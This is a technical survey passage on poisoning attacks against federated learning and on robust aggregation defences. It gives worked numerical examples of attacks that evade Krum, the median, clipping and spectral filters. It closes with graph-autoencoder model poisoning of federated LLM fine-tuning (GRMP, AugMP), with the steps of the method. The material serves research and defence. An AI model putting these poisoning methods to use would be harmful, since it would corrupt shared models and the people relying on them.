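Robust rules are still less accurate than plain averaging under this attack. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data. With 40% of clients Byzantine, accuracy was 14.8% under Multi-Krum and 31.8% under the median. FedTether, the method the paper proposes, reached 56.6%, almost exactly matching undefended averaging. Krum's proof allows at most three Byzantine clients out of ten, so Multi-Krum's collapse with four isn't surprising. But Multi-Krum also did worse than averaging with three, on CIFAR-100, a similar task with a hundred classes. It reached 20.2% and the median 23.4%, against 35.5% for averaging. On handwritten digits, every method stayed near its maximum accuracy, so success on that task alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

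### Reversing the step

Robustness guarantees usually limit the distance between the server's output and the honest mean. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argue in *Fall of Empires* that training instead needs the output to point in broadly the same direction as the true gradient. The inner product of the two vectors, which is their cosine similarity multiplied by their lengths, measures this. If it is negative, a small step increases the model's error.

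An aggregate can stay within a bounded distance of the true gradient and still point the opposite way. As training converges, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in honest updates remains, so even a modest error can eventually exceed the gradient and reverse the update's direction. Xie and colleagues therefore call an aggregation rule tolerant only if the expected inner product between its output and the true gradient is never negative.

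Their attack, inner product manipulation, sends a negative multiple of the honest mean:

false update = −c × honest mean

The best multiplier c depends on the aggregation rule. Against the median, c should be large. Suppose 12 of 25 clients are Byzantine and the honest mean in some coordinate is positive. If all 12 send values below every honest value, the median is the smallest honest value. If that value is negative, the median has the wrong sign. In Xie and colleagues' smallest example, the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2, so the median is −0.1.

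Xie and colleagues prove that this reverses the expected median once every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), where σ is a lower limit on the honest standard deviation. With 13 honest clients, the threshold is 0.29σ, which is a worst case over all distributions. If honest values are normal, the smallest of 13 is on average about 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack also works on much larger gradients.

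Against Krum, c should be small. The Byzantine clients send identical vectors just on the opposite side of zero from the honest mean, which keeps their scores low. Suppose there are six honest values between 0 and 0.5 and three false values of −0.1. Each false value scores 0.0244, and the lowest score among the honest values is 0.0304. Krum selects the value with the lowest score, so it returns −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22.

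Attackers have to coordinate against both the median and Krum. Against the median, their gradients must all fall on the same side of the honest ones. Xie and colleagues think an earlier experiment with flipped labels found the median safe because it probably scattered false gradients on both sides. Against Krum, the attackers must all send copies of the same gradient. An earlier test of Krum also used reversed gradients, but it scaled them up so much that Krum rejected them.

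Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, repeating each run ten times. They let training progress normally before 12 clients attacked the median, or 11 attacked Krum. The median failed for positive c, and training stalled at c = 0, when the attackers sent zeros. Krum failed at c = 0.1 and c = 1 but resisted the attack at c = 10. The attack on Krum at c = 0.1 succeeded with only 14 honest clients, although the proof requires more than 2(c + 2)²/c² + 2, which is 884 for that value of c.

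The attack fails in the running example. Every honest client would raise the first parameter by at least 0.8, so the median can't turn negative there. Krum also narrowly resists the attack at c = 0.1, because honest client 3 scores 2.63 and the false vectors score 2.81. The honest mean has length 1 and the honest standard deviation along it is only 0.17, so false vectors can't move far in that direction without standing out. An attacker would do better to wait until the mean has shrunk.

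The original attackers knew every honest update. They could also estimate the mean from their own data, but recent tests have tended to give them more knowledge. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), the attackers search in every round for the multiplier that moves the server's output furthest from the honest mean, which requires knowing the honest updates and the aggregation rule. This search maximises distance rather than reversal, so the attack is not quite the one Xie and colleagues analysed.

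Yue and colleagues show that attackers can reverse a plain average only if the multiplier c exceeds the number of honest clients divided by the number of Byzantine ones. With ten honest and two Byzantine clients, c must exceed 5, and a vector five times as long as the honest mean may be easy to notice. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) tested inner product manipulation with those numbers of clients. The attack damaged two earlier methods, but the false updates were longer than those methods' guarantees allow, so the attackers weren't hiding within the normal spread. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that its rule beats competitors against the same attack when many clients are malicious.

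Some recent defences haven't been tested against either attack. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes both but assumes that malicious clients act independently. Its method did well in tests against flipped labels, flipped signs and random noise, but that is weak evidence that it would work against clients who collude.

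### The largest shift that distances allow

The shift in A Little Is Enough comes from a formula about majorities, and it may leave much of the available room unused. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, fix a direction and then search for the largest γ that still looks normal. They define normal in two ways:

- **Min-Max:** the false update's greatest distance from any honest update is no more than the greatest distance between two honest updates.
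- **Min-Sum:** the sum of squared distances from the false update to all honest updates is no more than the largest such sum for an honest update.

The Min-Sum condition lets the false update be at most as far from the honest mean as the most distant honest update. This is because, for any vector, the sum of squared distances to the honest updates equals the number of honest clients times the vector's squared distance from their mean, plus a constant. In the running example, the limit is 2.01, and the false update (1, −2) is just within it at a distance of 2.00.

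Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions: opposite to the honest mean, opposite to the signs of its coordinates, and opposite to the vector of honest standard deviations. The third moves each coordinate in proportion to its standard deviation, so the largest changes fall where there is the most room to hide them. The table shows the attacks' effect on the running example, where the greatest distance between two honest updates is 4.

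| Attack | False update | Distance from honest mean | Error of plain mean | Error of median | Error of Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough, z = 0.57 | (0.91, −0.80) | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Inner product manipulation, c = 0.1 | (−0.10, 0) | 1.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Min-Max, against the mean | (−2.26, 0) | 3.26 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Min-Max, against the standard deviations | (0.77, −1.98) | 1.99 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

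Min-Max constrains only distance, so it also permits (−2.26, 0), which is almost 20 standard deviations from the honest mean along the first axis. That gradient nearly halts a server that takes the plain mean, but the median and Krum both discard it. Krum's error of 1.00 is the same error it makes without the attack when it picks honest client 2 or 4. The version that follows the standard deviations moves a shorter distance but does much more damage to both robust rules.

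The best direction also depends on the task. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that opposing the mean reduced a model trained with Krum to random guessing on a dataset of shopping records but raised accuracy on handwritten digits.

Attackers fall into four types, depending on whether they know the honest updates and whether they know the aggregation rule. An attacker who lacks the honest updates can substitute gradients computed on its own clients' data. Min-Max and Min-Sum don't use the aggregation rule. An attacker who knows the rule can drop the distance limits in these attacks and search directly for the γ that does the most harm.

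As in the other attacks, the Byzantine clients coordinate by all sending the same vector. Against Multi-Krum, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr choose the largest γ at which the rule still accepts every false vector, because each accepted false vector displaces an honest one.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment had 50 clients with 1,000 images each. 20% of the clients were malicious and couldn't see the honest updates. A Little Is Enough lowered accuracy by 30.0 percentage points. Their own attacks lowered it by 44.5 points without knowledge of the server's aggregation rule and 45.6 with it. This small difference suggests that a server gains little by keeping its rule secret if attackers can estimate the honest spread.

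*FedReview* (2024), however, found Min-Max and Min-Sum ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defence at all. With the direction opposite to the mean, the false update is −λ times the honest mean, where

λ = γ / (length of honest mean) − 1

To reverse an average when 20% of clients are Byzantine, λ must exceed 4, so γ must be more than five times the length of the honest mean. The distance limits tie γ to the spread of honest gradients, which can be that large when each client sends a single noisy gradient. When clients train for many steps before reporting, the useful part of their updates accumulates and the mean grows relative to the spread. *FedReview* notes that earlier tests used single gradients or few local steps.

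The two results are therefore compatible, and both fit the principle that the attack is strong when honest noise is large compared with honest progress. *FedReview*'s explanation concerns a shift against the mean, though, and doesn't obviously rule out harm in other directions. Researchers still use Min-Max as a standard test, and *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking* uses it as the only attack in its main comparison. *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) argues that results can also be disappointing because attackers who coordinate only within each round partly cancel their own effect over many rounds.

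### What a million coordinates change

Typical distances grow with the square root of the number of parameters, an effect that motivated Bulyan and is easy to miss in two-dimensional examples. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary independently in each, with the same standard deviation σ. An honest update then typically lies √1,000,000 × σ = 1000σ from the mean. If the coordinates are normally distributed, nearly all honest updates lie within a few σ of that distance.

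If the attackers shift every coordinate by 0.25σ, no coordinate looks unusual, because about 80% of honest values deviate by more than that. The shift has length 0.25σ × 1000 = 250σ, which is enough to reverse a gradient shorter than 250σ if the attackers choose the signs to oppose it.

This explains why one false update can be enough against Krum. Two honest updates deviate from the mean in unrelated directions, so they lie about 1414σ apart, while the false update is only about 1031σ from each honest one. The false update therefore has the closest neighbours, even when there are no other false updates.

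But the false update is also suspiciously close to the mean, at 250σ, while every honest update lies at about 1000σ. Defences that reject only distant updates will miss it, though a server could also set a minimum distance from the mean or investigate when several clients send the same vector.

The attackers can respond by adding noise. If each one adds its own random vector of length 968σ to its false update, that update lies 1000σ from the mean and 1414σ from any honest update, the same distance as between two honest updates. The false updates are still about 1369σ from each other, slightly closer than honest pairs, so Krum would still tend to select one of them. Min-Max reaches a normal distance differently. Under the same assumptions, it allows a shift of about 1000σ, four times the shift in the noisy attack, all in the harmful direction.

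A server that knew the direction in which attackers shift their updates would detect the false updates immediately. Honest updates have a standard deviation of only σ along any single direction fixed in advance, while the false updates lie 250 or even 1000 standard deviations from the honest mean along the attackers' direction.

All of this assumes that the coordinates are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, every honest update would deviate along a single line, with a standard deviation of 1000σ. A shift of 250σ along that line would be a quarter of a standard deviation, which is an unremarkable distance from the mean. Real updates are partly correlated, so attackers gain from knowing which coordinates vary together.

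### The error that no rule can avoid

Robust statistics gives a limit on what any server can achieve, and this limit depends on direction in the same way. The earlier example of zeros and ones shows why if we replace the ones with a number t. Suppose a share ε of clients send t, and the server's only information is that the honest variance along some line is at most λ and that up to a share ε of clients may be lying.

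The honest mean is 0 if those clients are lying and εt if everyone is honest. In the second case the variance is ε(1 − ε)t², which can't exceed λ. At the largest permitted t, the two possible means differ by

εt = √(ελ / (1 − ε))

Whatever the server outputs is wrong by at least half that amount in one of the two cases. The attackers can choose the line, and their best choice is the direction in which honest updates vary most. The variance in that direction is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, λ_max. The unavoidable error is therefore of the order

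√(ε × λ_max)

In the running example, λ_max is 2, along the second axis, and the formula gives √(2/7 × 2) ≈ 0.76. Along the first axis, where the variance is 0.028, it gives only 0.09.

*Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017) states that this bound is optimal up to constant factors for general distributions, so some rules come close to it. Several conditions apply:

- The covariance must be bounded, and the server needs a reasonable estimate of λ_max. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, note that without such a limit a few false vectors can make the honest mean impossible to recover.
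- The corrupted share must be below one half, and the constant factor gets worse near that point. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) constructs two distributions, with variances of about 1, that the server can't tell apart although their means differ by 1/√(1 − 2ε). The gap is 3.2 at 45% corruption and 10 at 49.5%.
- The bound assumes nothing else about honest updates. If their fourth moments are also suitably bounded, which limits how often extreme values occur, the error can fall to the order of ε^(3/4) × √λ_max. With 1% corruption that is about a third as large.

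In high dimensions, the median, trimmed mean and geometric median can have errors far above this limit. Choudhary and colleagues list worst-case errors for these rules that contain an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. With a million independent coordinates and 20% of clients Byzantine, the limit is on the order of 0.45σ, while these rules allow errors on the order of 450σ. An attacker can bias every coordinate slightly, and a rule that treats coordinates separately doesn't measure the combined bias.

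Rules that reach the better bound find the direction in which the received updates vary most. If that variance exceeds a threshold, they reduce the weight of updates far out in that direction, and repeat until the variance is acceptable. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr propose a simplified version that removes a fixed share of the updates, starting with the most extreme. It cut the worst loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.8 to 6.1 percentage points when clients had similar data. On a handwriting dataset where each client is a different writer, it had a clear advantage only against attackers who couldn't see honest updates.

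These methods need many clients as well as a good threshold. Fifty vectors can vary around their mean in at most 49 directions, so in the million-parameter example the total variance of about 1,000,000σ² averages about 20,000σ² per direction. If ten of the fifty clients shift their gradients by 250σ in the same direction, they add only about 10,000σ² to the variance in that direction, too little for the check to flag. With 5,000 clients and the same share of attackers, the honest variance in any direction would be only a few hundred σ², and the shift would be obvious.

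The threshold also gives attackers room to hide. Choudhary and colleagues note that it has to be well above the honest variance, or the server would discard honest clients, and that implementations set it at about √20 ≈ 4.5 times λ_max. Their attack, HIDRA, places all false updates in the direction opposite to the honest mean, just close enough to stay under the threshold. For the running example, their formula gives roughly (−4.5, 0). That is 33 honest standard deviations out along the first axis, but the check accepts it because the threshold comes from the much larger variance along the second. The average becomes (−0.58, 0), so the model moves backwards.

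HIDRA does the most damage in large models. The time needed to find the direction of greatest variance exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and Choudhary and colleagues estimate that 10,000 parameters would take 150 seconds on one processor core. Practical versions of the defence therefore split each update into blocks of perhaps 1,000 parameters and check each block separately. The attackers bias every block up to its own threshold. With a thousand blocks, the combined error is √1000 ≈ 32 times the error in one. In several of Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, corrupting 20% of the vectors reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%, whereas earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5%.

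They also show that, for some sets of vectors, any rule with the stronger guarantee could be used to find the direction of greatest variance with little extra work, so an efficient rule would also provide an efficient way to find that direction. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) has since presented a rule with a strong bound whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of its input. It reports that the rule neutralises many existing attacks and reduces accuracy only slightly when nobody attacks. But a better algorithm can only remove the factor of √d. The error of order √(ελ_max) remains, and it grows with the disagreement among honest clients.

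## How do attackers exploit unequal clients and past rounds?

Averaging over several rounds reduces the noise in honest updates, but differences between clients' data persist, so attackers can disguise malicious updates as normal variation in every round. Attackers can also push the model in the same direction each round, so that errors too small to notice in one round add up.

### Copying an honest client

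Robust rules can fail on heterogeneous data even without an attacker. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with the three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

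The mimic attack creates a similar imbalance on purpose. All the Byzantine clients copy the same honest client's update every round, so the server gives that client's data too much weight. The server can't reject the copies for their content without also rejecting the honest client's update. The attackers can add a little noise so that the copies aren't identical. They must also see their target's update before sending their own, which is harder to arrange.

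In the running example, suppose both Byzantine clients copy honest client 5 and send (1.2, −2). The median becomes (1.2, −1), with an error of 1.02, and Krum returns (1.2, −2), with an error of 2.01. This does about as much damage as the lie (1, −2) did, although every vector the server receives now matches an honest client's update. The plain mean's error is again 0.57.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. When clients had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% under every rule. When the digits were divided unevenly among them, accuracy fell to 37.3% under Krum, 64.3% under the median and 78.9% under the geometric median, while plain averaging still reached 92.7%.

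### Averaging before aggregating

Krum and the median fail here because they look for a typical client, and with heterogeneous data there may not be one. Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, makes the inputs more typical before the rule sees them:

1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them into buckets of s.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule to the bucket averages.

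Using buckets of two (s = 2) halves the expected squared distance between two honest inputs. But one Byzantine client contaminates its whole bucket, so the Byzantine share of the inputs can double. The theory therefore requires that fewer than a quarter of clients be Byzantine for the median and geometric median, and fewer than an eighth for Krum.

The running example has too many liars for bucketing. Its seven clients form three pairs and one single, and the two liars land in the same pair only one time in seven. Otherwise, they contaminate two of the four buckets, which leaves no honest majority.

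In the mimic experiment, buckets of two raised accuracy from 37.3% to 53.2% for Krum, from 64.3% to 78.6% for the median, and from 78.9% to 91.2% for the geometric median. Krum's final accuracy may be lower partly because 20% of clients were Byzantine, which is more than its theorem covers.

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the spread only on average over random shuffles, and that an unlucky shuffle can leave the server worse off. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. Comparing every pair of updates takes about as much computation as Krum.

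They also ran both methods in the digit experiment described earlier. The table shows each rule's accuracy in per cent under the worst of the five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Mixing improves every worst case, but it can make individual results worse. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone, 81.3% with mixing and 39.8% with bucketing. The mimic attack was one of the easier attacks in this test, and all four rules reached at least 96% against it with mixing.

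The running example shows how mixing can backfire. Suppose both liars send (1, −2), and the server averages each update with its four nearest neighbours:

| Client | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (1.2, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Honest 2 | (0.9, 1) | (0.96, 0) |
| Honest 3 | (0.8, 0) | (0.92, −0.8) |
| Honest 4 | (0.9, −1) | (0.98, −1.4) |
| Honest 5 | (1.2, −2) | (0.98, −1.4) |
| Both liars | (1, −2) | (0.98, −1.4) |

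After mixing, four of the seven vectors coincide, so Krum, the median and the geometric median all return (0.98, −1.4). Krum's error falls from 2 to 1.4 because it no longer returns the attackers' original vector, while the median's error rises from 1 to 1.4. Mixing cuts the average squared spread of the honest clients' vectors from 2.03 to 0.39, but it also averages false vectors into them, which moves the mean of the five to (0.97, −0.72).

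None of this contradicts the guarantee. The robustness coefficient κ limits a rule's error over all possible inputs, so a method can lower that limit while making some particular inputs worse. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

For seven clients, two of them Byzantine, this is 3.2 × (κ + 1), which is larger than κ. The formula can guarantee an improvement only if fewer than one client in nine is Byzantine. In the paper's digit experiment, where 4 of 17 clients are Byzantine, it gives 2.5 × (κ + 1), which is also larger than κ. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the large experimental gains in the first table.

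Neither method removes the error floor imposed by heterogeneous data. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that the floor disappears if one model can fit every client's data, as very large models often can. Honest gradients then all shrink to zero near the end of training, so attackers can no longer hide in the differences between them. But the theorem requires the squared honest spread to be less than 1/(60cδ) times the squared length of the honest mean, where δ is the Byzantine share and c is a constant that depends on the rule. With 20% Byzantine clients and c = 1, the ratio must be below about 0.08, but it is 2.03 in the running example.

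### Hiding in the densest group

Many defences assume that the updates closest together are the honest ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, examined whether this densest group is near the honest mean. They split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 honest clients, trained for 200 rounds, and plotted the gradients from six random rounds in two dimensions. In each plot, a dense group of honest gradients lay to one side of the mean. They call this gradient skew and report the same pattern on other datasets. The plots suggest a skew but don't show how large it is, because they use locally linear embedding, which preserves relations between neighbours but not overall distances.

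When client data is skewed, a rule that favours the dense group of updates discards the clients who would have balanced it. Suppose nine honest clients each send one number, six of them 0 and three of them 3, so the honest mean is 1. Three Byzantine clients also send 0. A server that keeps the nine updates closest together will keep all the zeros, discard the three honest clients with unusual data, and output 0, whereas the plain mean of all twelve updates would be 0.75.

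STRIKE, the attack that Liu and colleagues built on this idea, has two stages:

1. The attackers find the dense group. In a skewed distribution, the median and the densest point usually lie on the same side of the mean, so the attackers draw a line from the honest mean towards the honest median. They select the n − 2f honest gradients that lie furthest along it.
2. They start from the average of this group and move away from the honest mean, in proportion to the group's standard deviation in each coordinate. They stop when their distance to some member of the group reaches the greatest distance between two members. A further setting can strengthen or weaken the shift.

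The selected honest clients and the attackers together number n − f, the number of honest clients a rule is designed for. The attackers need to know the honest gradients but not the aggregation rule. They gain little in the running example, because the dense group (honest clients 2, 3 and 4) averages (0.87, 0), only 0.13 from the honest mean.

Liu and colleagues compared STRIKE with six older attacks on seven defences. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the defences, on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from many writers. "Older" means the most damaging of the six against that defence. DnC, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method, removes updates that are extreme in the direction of greatest variance.

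| Defence | CIFAR-10, older | CIFAR-10, STRIKE | FEMNIST, older | FEMNIST, STRIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 22.1 |
| Median | 49.2 | 48.3 | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| Geometric median | 53.6 | 52.9 | 66.2 | 39.4 |
| Centred clipping | 51.0 | 50.7 | 72.1 | 18.9 |
| DnC | 60.8 | 59.2 | 75.4 | 17.6 |

The attack's advantage is small on CIFAR-10, and for several defences it is within the variation between runs, but on FEMNIST it is mostly very large. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because FEMNIST gradients are more skewed, which fits their finding that the advantage narrowed as they made clients' data more alike.

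Neighbour mixing seems to weaken defences against STRIKE. On ImageNet-12, a small subset of a standard photo collection, accuracy under STRIKE fell with mixing from 43.0% to 39.6% for the median, from 43.3% to 40.4% for the geometric median and from 53.4% to 38.9% for DnC. A drop would be expected, since mixing pulls each update towards its nearest neighbours and therefore towards the dense group. Mixing did well in Allouah and colleagues' tests, but none of their five attacks targeted skew.

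### Momentum and a reference from the last round

A server that remembers earlier rounds has more to compare an update with. The simplest way to use the past is momentum, in which each client sends a running average instead of its latest gradient:

new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × new gradient

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients. If the noise is independent between rounds and the model changes slowly, the noise's standard deviation falls by a factor of √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), to about 23% of the original. Clients must do this averaging themselves, because a server that smooths only its own output still aggregates noisy updates.

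If the disagreement over the second parameter in the running example were all noise, momentum with β = 0.9 would shrink its standard deviation from 1.41 to 0.32, putting the lie (1, −2) six standard deviations from the mean. But if the clients disagreed because of their data, momentum would not reduce the disagreement. In Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments on heterogeneous data, momentum alone wasn't enough against the A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation attacks, and adding bucketing helped.

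Centred clipping uses the past as a reference point. The server starts from the previous round's aggregate, v, and limits how far each client can pull the result away from it:

output = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The server counts an update in full if it is within distance τ of v and shortens any larger deviation from v to length τ, so no client can move the output by more than τ/n. Unlike Krum, this rule excludes no clients, so those with unusual data keep some influence.

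Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 1 in the running example. Against two liars who send (1, −2), centred clipping outputs (0.97, −0.29). Its error of 0.29 is half the plain mean's and much smaller than the other robust rules' errors. Centred clipping also did well against the mimic attack, keeping 91.5% accuracy without bucketing.

The radius τ is hard to choose, however, because it should depend on the spread of honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues call adapting it automatically an important open question. Özfatura and colleagues found that a radius of 0.1 combined with strong momentum stopped the model from learning on heterogeneous data, even without an attack, while a radius of 10 or more made training more prone to diverge. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet-12 tests, centred clipping's accuracy stayed between 8% and 21% under every attack, including crude ones that other rules withstood.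 A badly chosen radius may also explain this result.

### Attacking the reference

A client can compute the reference, which is the previous aggregate, because the server broadcasts the model every round. The client subtracts one model from the next and divides by the learning rate. Özfatura and colleagues' attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, uses this method.

Older attacks start from the current honest mean and add a harmful shift. After the server clips such an update, part of it still points towards the honest mean and helps training. Suppose v is (0, 0) and τ is 1. The server shortens (1, −2) to (0.45, −0.89), which still moves the first parameter in the right direction. If the attackers send (0, −1) instead, the server doesn't shorten it, and the whole update does harm.

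Clipping also treats updates at the same distance from v alike, whichever way they point. The attackers choose a shift at right angles to the reference, because a reversed update would be easier to notice. Honest updates in large models often barely resemble the previous aggregate, because they are mostly noise. With τ = 1 and β = 0.9, the mean of the honest updates had an average cosine similarity to the reference of 0.07, compared with 0.44 for the false updates. A server that checked angles against the reference would therefore rate the false updates as more normal than the honest ones.

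A sideways shift does little harm in one round, so the attack depends on repeating it in the same direction. A hundred shifts of length 1 move the model by 100 if they all point the same way, by about 10 if their directions are unrelated, and never by more than 1 if they alternate between opposite directions.

A Little Is Enough has this consistency by accident, because its shift follows the honest clients' standard deviations, which change slowly during training. Özfatura and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.94 between its shifts in consecutive rounds, rising to 0.995 when clients used momentum with β = 0.9. The attack was effective against the trimmed mean, but when they reversed the sign of the shift in every other round, the model trained normally. This supports the argument in *PoisonedFL* that attackers need to coordinate across rounds as well as within them.

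Momentum therefore helps both defenders and attackers. It reduces the variation among honest updates that attackers hide in, but it also keeps the reference steadier from round to round, so a shift at right angles to the reference keeps pointing the same way. On CIFAR-10, with similar data across clients and β = 0.99, the value centred clipping's designers recommend, the new attack still cut accuracy by nearly 35%.

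Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centred clipping to make the reference harder for attackers to predict. The server sorts clients by their cosine similarity to the previous aggregate and divides them into clusters. It then forms buckets by drawing one random client from each cluster, to separate attackers who send similar updates. It clips the first bucket's average against the old reference, uses the result as the reference for the second bucket, and so on. In their tests with β = 0.9, accuracy came close to that achieved without attackers. They acknowledge a weakness against the A Little Is Enough attack, whose false updates can fall into several clusters and so end up in the same bucket.

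### A few sensitive parameters

Attackers who shift every parameter by a small amount need many rounds, and larger shifts get them caught. *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) measured how large a shift Multi-Krum tolerates from the A Little Is Enough attack, using 25 clients with similar data, 5 of them Byzantine. With shifts of up to one standard deviation, Multi-Krum accepted every false update, and accuracy was between 45% and 56%. At 1.5 standard deviations, it rejected them all and accuracy recovered to 87%.

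Their hybrid sparse attack makes large shifts only where they matter most:

false update = honest mean − (z₁ on most parameters, z₂ on a chosen few) × honest standard deviation

The small shift, z₁, comes from A Little Is Enough and is about 0.25 for these numbers of clients. The large shift, z₂, is 1.5. The attackers choose the few parameters with a pruning algorithm, which is designed to find the connections a neural network most needs. The algorithm requires a small amount of data and the network's architecture, which every client has.

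The large shifts barely affect the distances that Krum checks. If all parameters varied equally and the attackers chose 0.5% of them, those parameters would move six times as far, but the whole shift would be only about 8% longer.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, momentum of 0.9 and 20% Byzantine clients. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Attack | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | Centred clipping |
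|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| A Little Is Enough | 49.7 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 59.7 |
| Relocated orthogonal perturbation | 87.3 | 55.6 | 34.4 | 28.9 |
| Min-Sum | 27.2 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.1 |
| Hybrid sparse attack | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 17.6 |

Relocated orthogonal perturbation was designed to defeat centred clipping. Of the three older attacks, it does the most damage against that rule, but it fails completely against Multi-Krum. It uses a shift of fixed length regardless of how much honest updates vary, which may be why a distance-based rule rejects it. The hybrid attack works against all four rules. Under this attack, average accuracy across eight rules was 13.2% with heterogeneous data and 42.1% with similar data, so it too depends on disagreement among honest clients.

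These attackers could see or predict the honest updates, although the paper reports that attackers who used only their own data did about as well. Many of the same researchers designed both of the newer attacks in the table, and the main comparison doesn't include bucketing, neighbour mixing or sequential centred clipping. Independent tests against these three defences would be more informative than further tests against the basic rules.

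### Keeping a record of each client

A server can also track how useful each client has been. In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues propose a server that tests every update on its own small dataset. A client whose update reduces the error on this data gains weight in proportion to the reduction. The new weight is a running average of old and new scores, so an honest client doesn't lose all its influence after one bad gradient. The proof requires only one honest client, not an honest majority, but it assumes that honest clients' data are fairly similar and that the server's data represent them.

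Remembering clients' past behavior also protects Byzantine clients, which can behave well to build trust and then attack. Molodtsov and colleagues therefore ignore any update that increases the error in the current round, regardless of the sender's record. A second version, AutoBant, drops the running average and searches in each round for the weights that most reduce the error on the server's data.

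A sideways shift may still pass this test at first. For a small step, the change in error depends only on how far the step moves along the gradient. The false update (1, −2) moves as far in the direction of the honest mean, (1, 0), as the honest mean does. If the server's data matched everyone's, the server would at first rate the attackers as highly as an average honest client. Once the second parameter had drifted far enough to raise the error noticeably, further shifts in that direction should start to fail the test. The server's data would then limit the total drift, even though no single round had exposed the attackers.

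## What do attacks that learn a graph of honest updates add?

The attacks described so far use simple summaries of honest updates, such as their mean, standard deviations or densest group. One group of researchers argues that attackers can do better by learning how honest updates relate to one another. Their attacks store these relations as a graph, rebuild the graph with a neural network, and use the rebuilt graph to produce a false update.

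The first of them, the graph-autoencoder attack, comes from *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on simple image classifiers. *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a variant called VGAE-MP the same year. Two papers then applied the idea to language models under the name graph representation-based model poisoning (GRMP): *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) in July, and *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) in November. The latest version, AugMP, comes from *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026),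 from May 2026. Kai Li is an author of all five.

### From a graph to a false update

The attacks differ in detail, but AugMP's steps show the general method:

1. The attackers obtain honest updates for the current round before sending their own.
2. They compute the cosine similarity between every pair of nodes in a graph and store the results in a table, the adjacency matrix.
3. They train a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each node into a short vector and then rebuilds the table from these vectors.
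4. They use the original and rebuilt tables to turn the honest updates into a new set of vectors, and each attacker picks one.
5. Each attacker adjusts its vector to increase the shared model's error, while limiting the vector's distance from the server's combined update and its similarity to the honest updates.

Step 4 is the spectral step. For each table, the attackers compute the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's total similarity on the diagonal and the negated pairwise similarities elsewhere. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular patterns over the nodes. The attackers measure how much of each original pattern the honest updates contain, then put the same amounts of the rebuilt patterns together:

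new updates = B̂ × Bᵀ × honest updates

The columns of B are the eigenvectors of the original graph, and those of B̂ are the eigenvectors of the rebuilt one.

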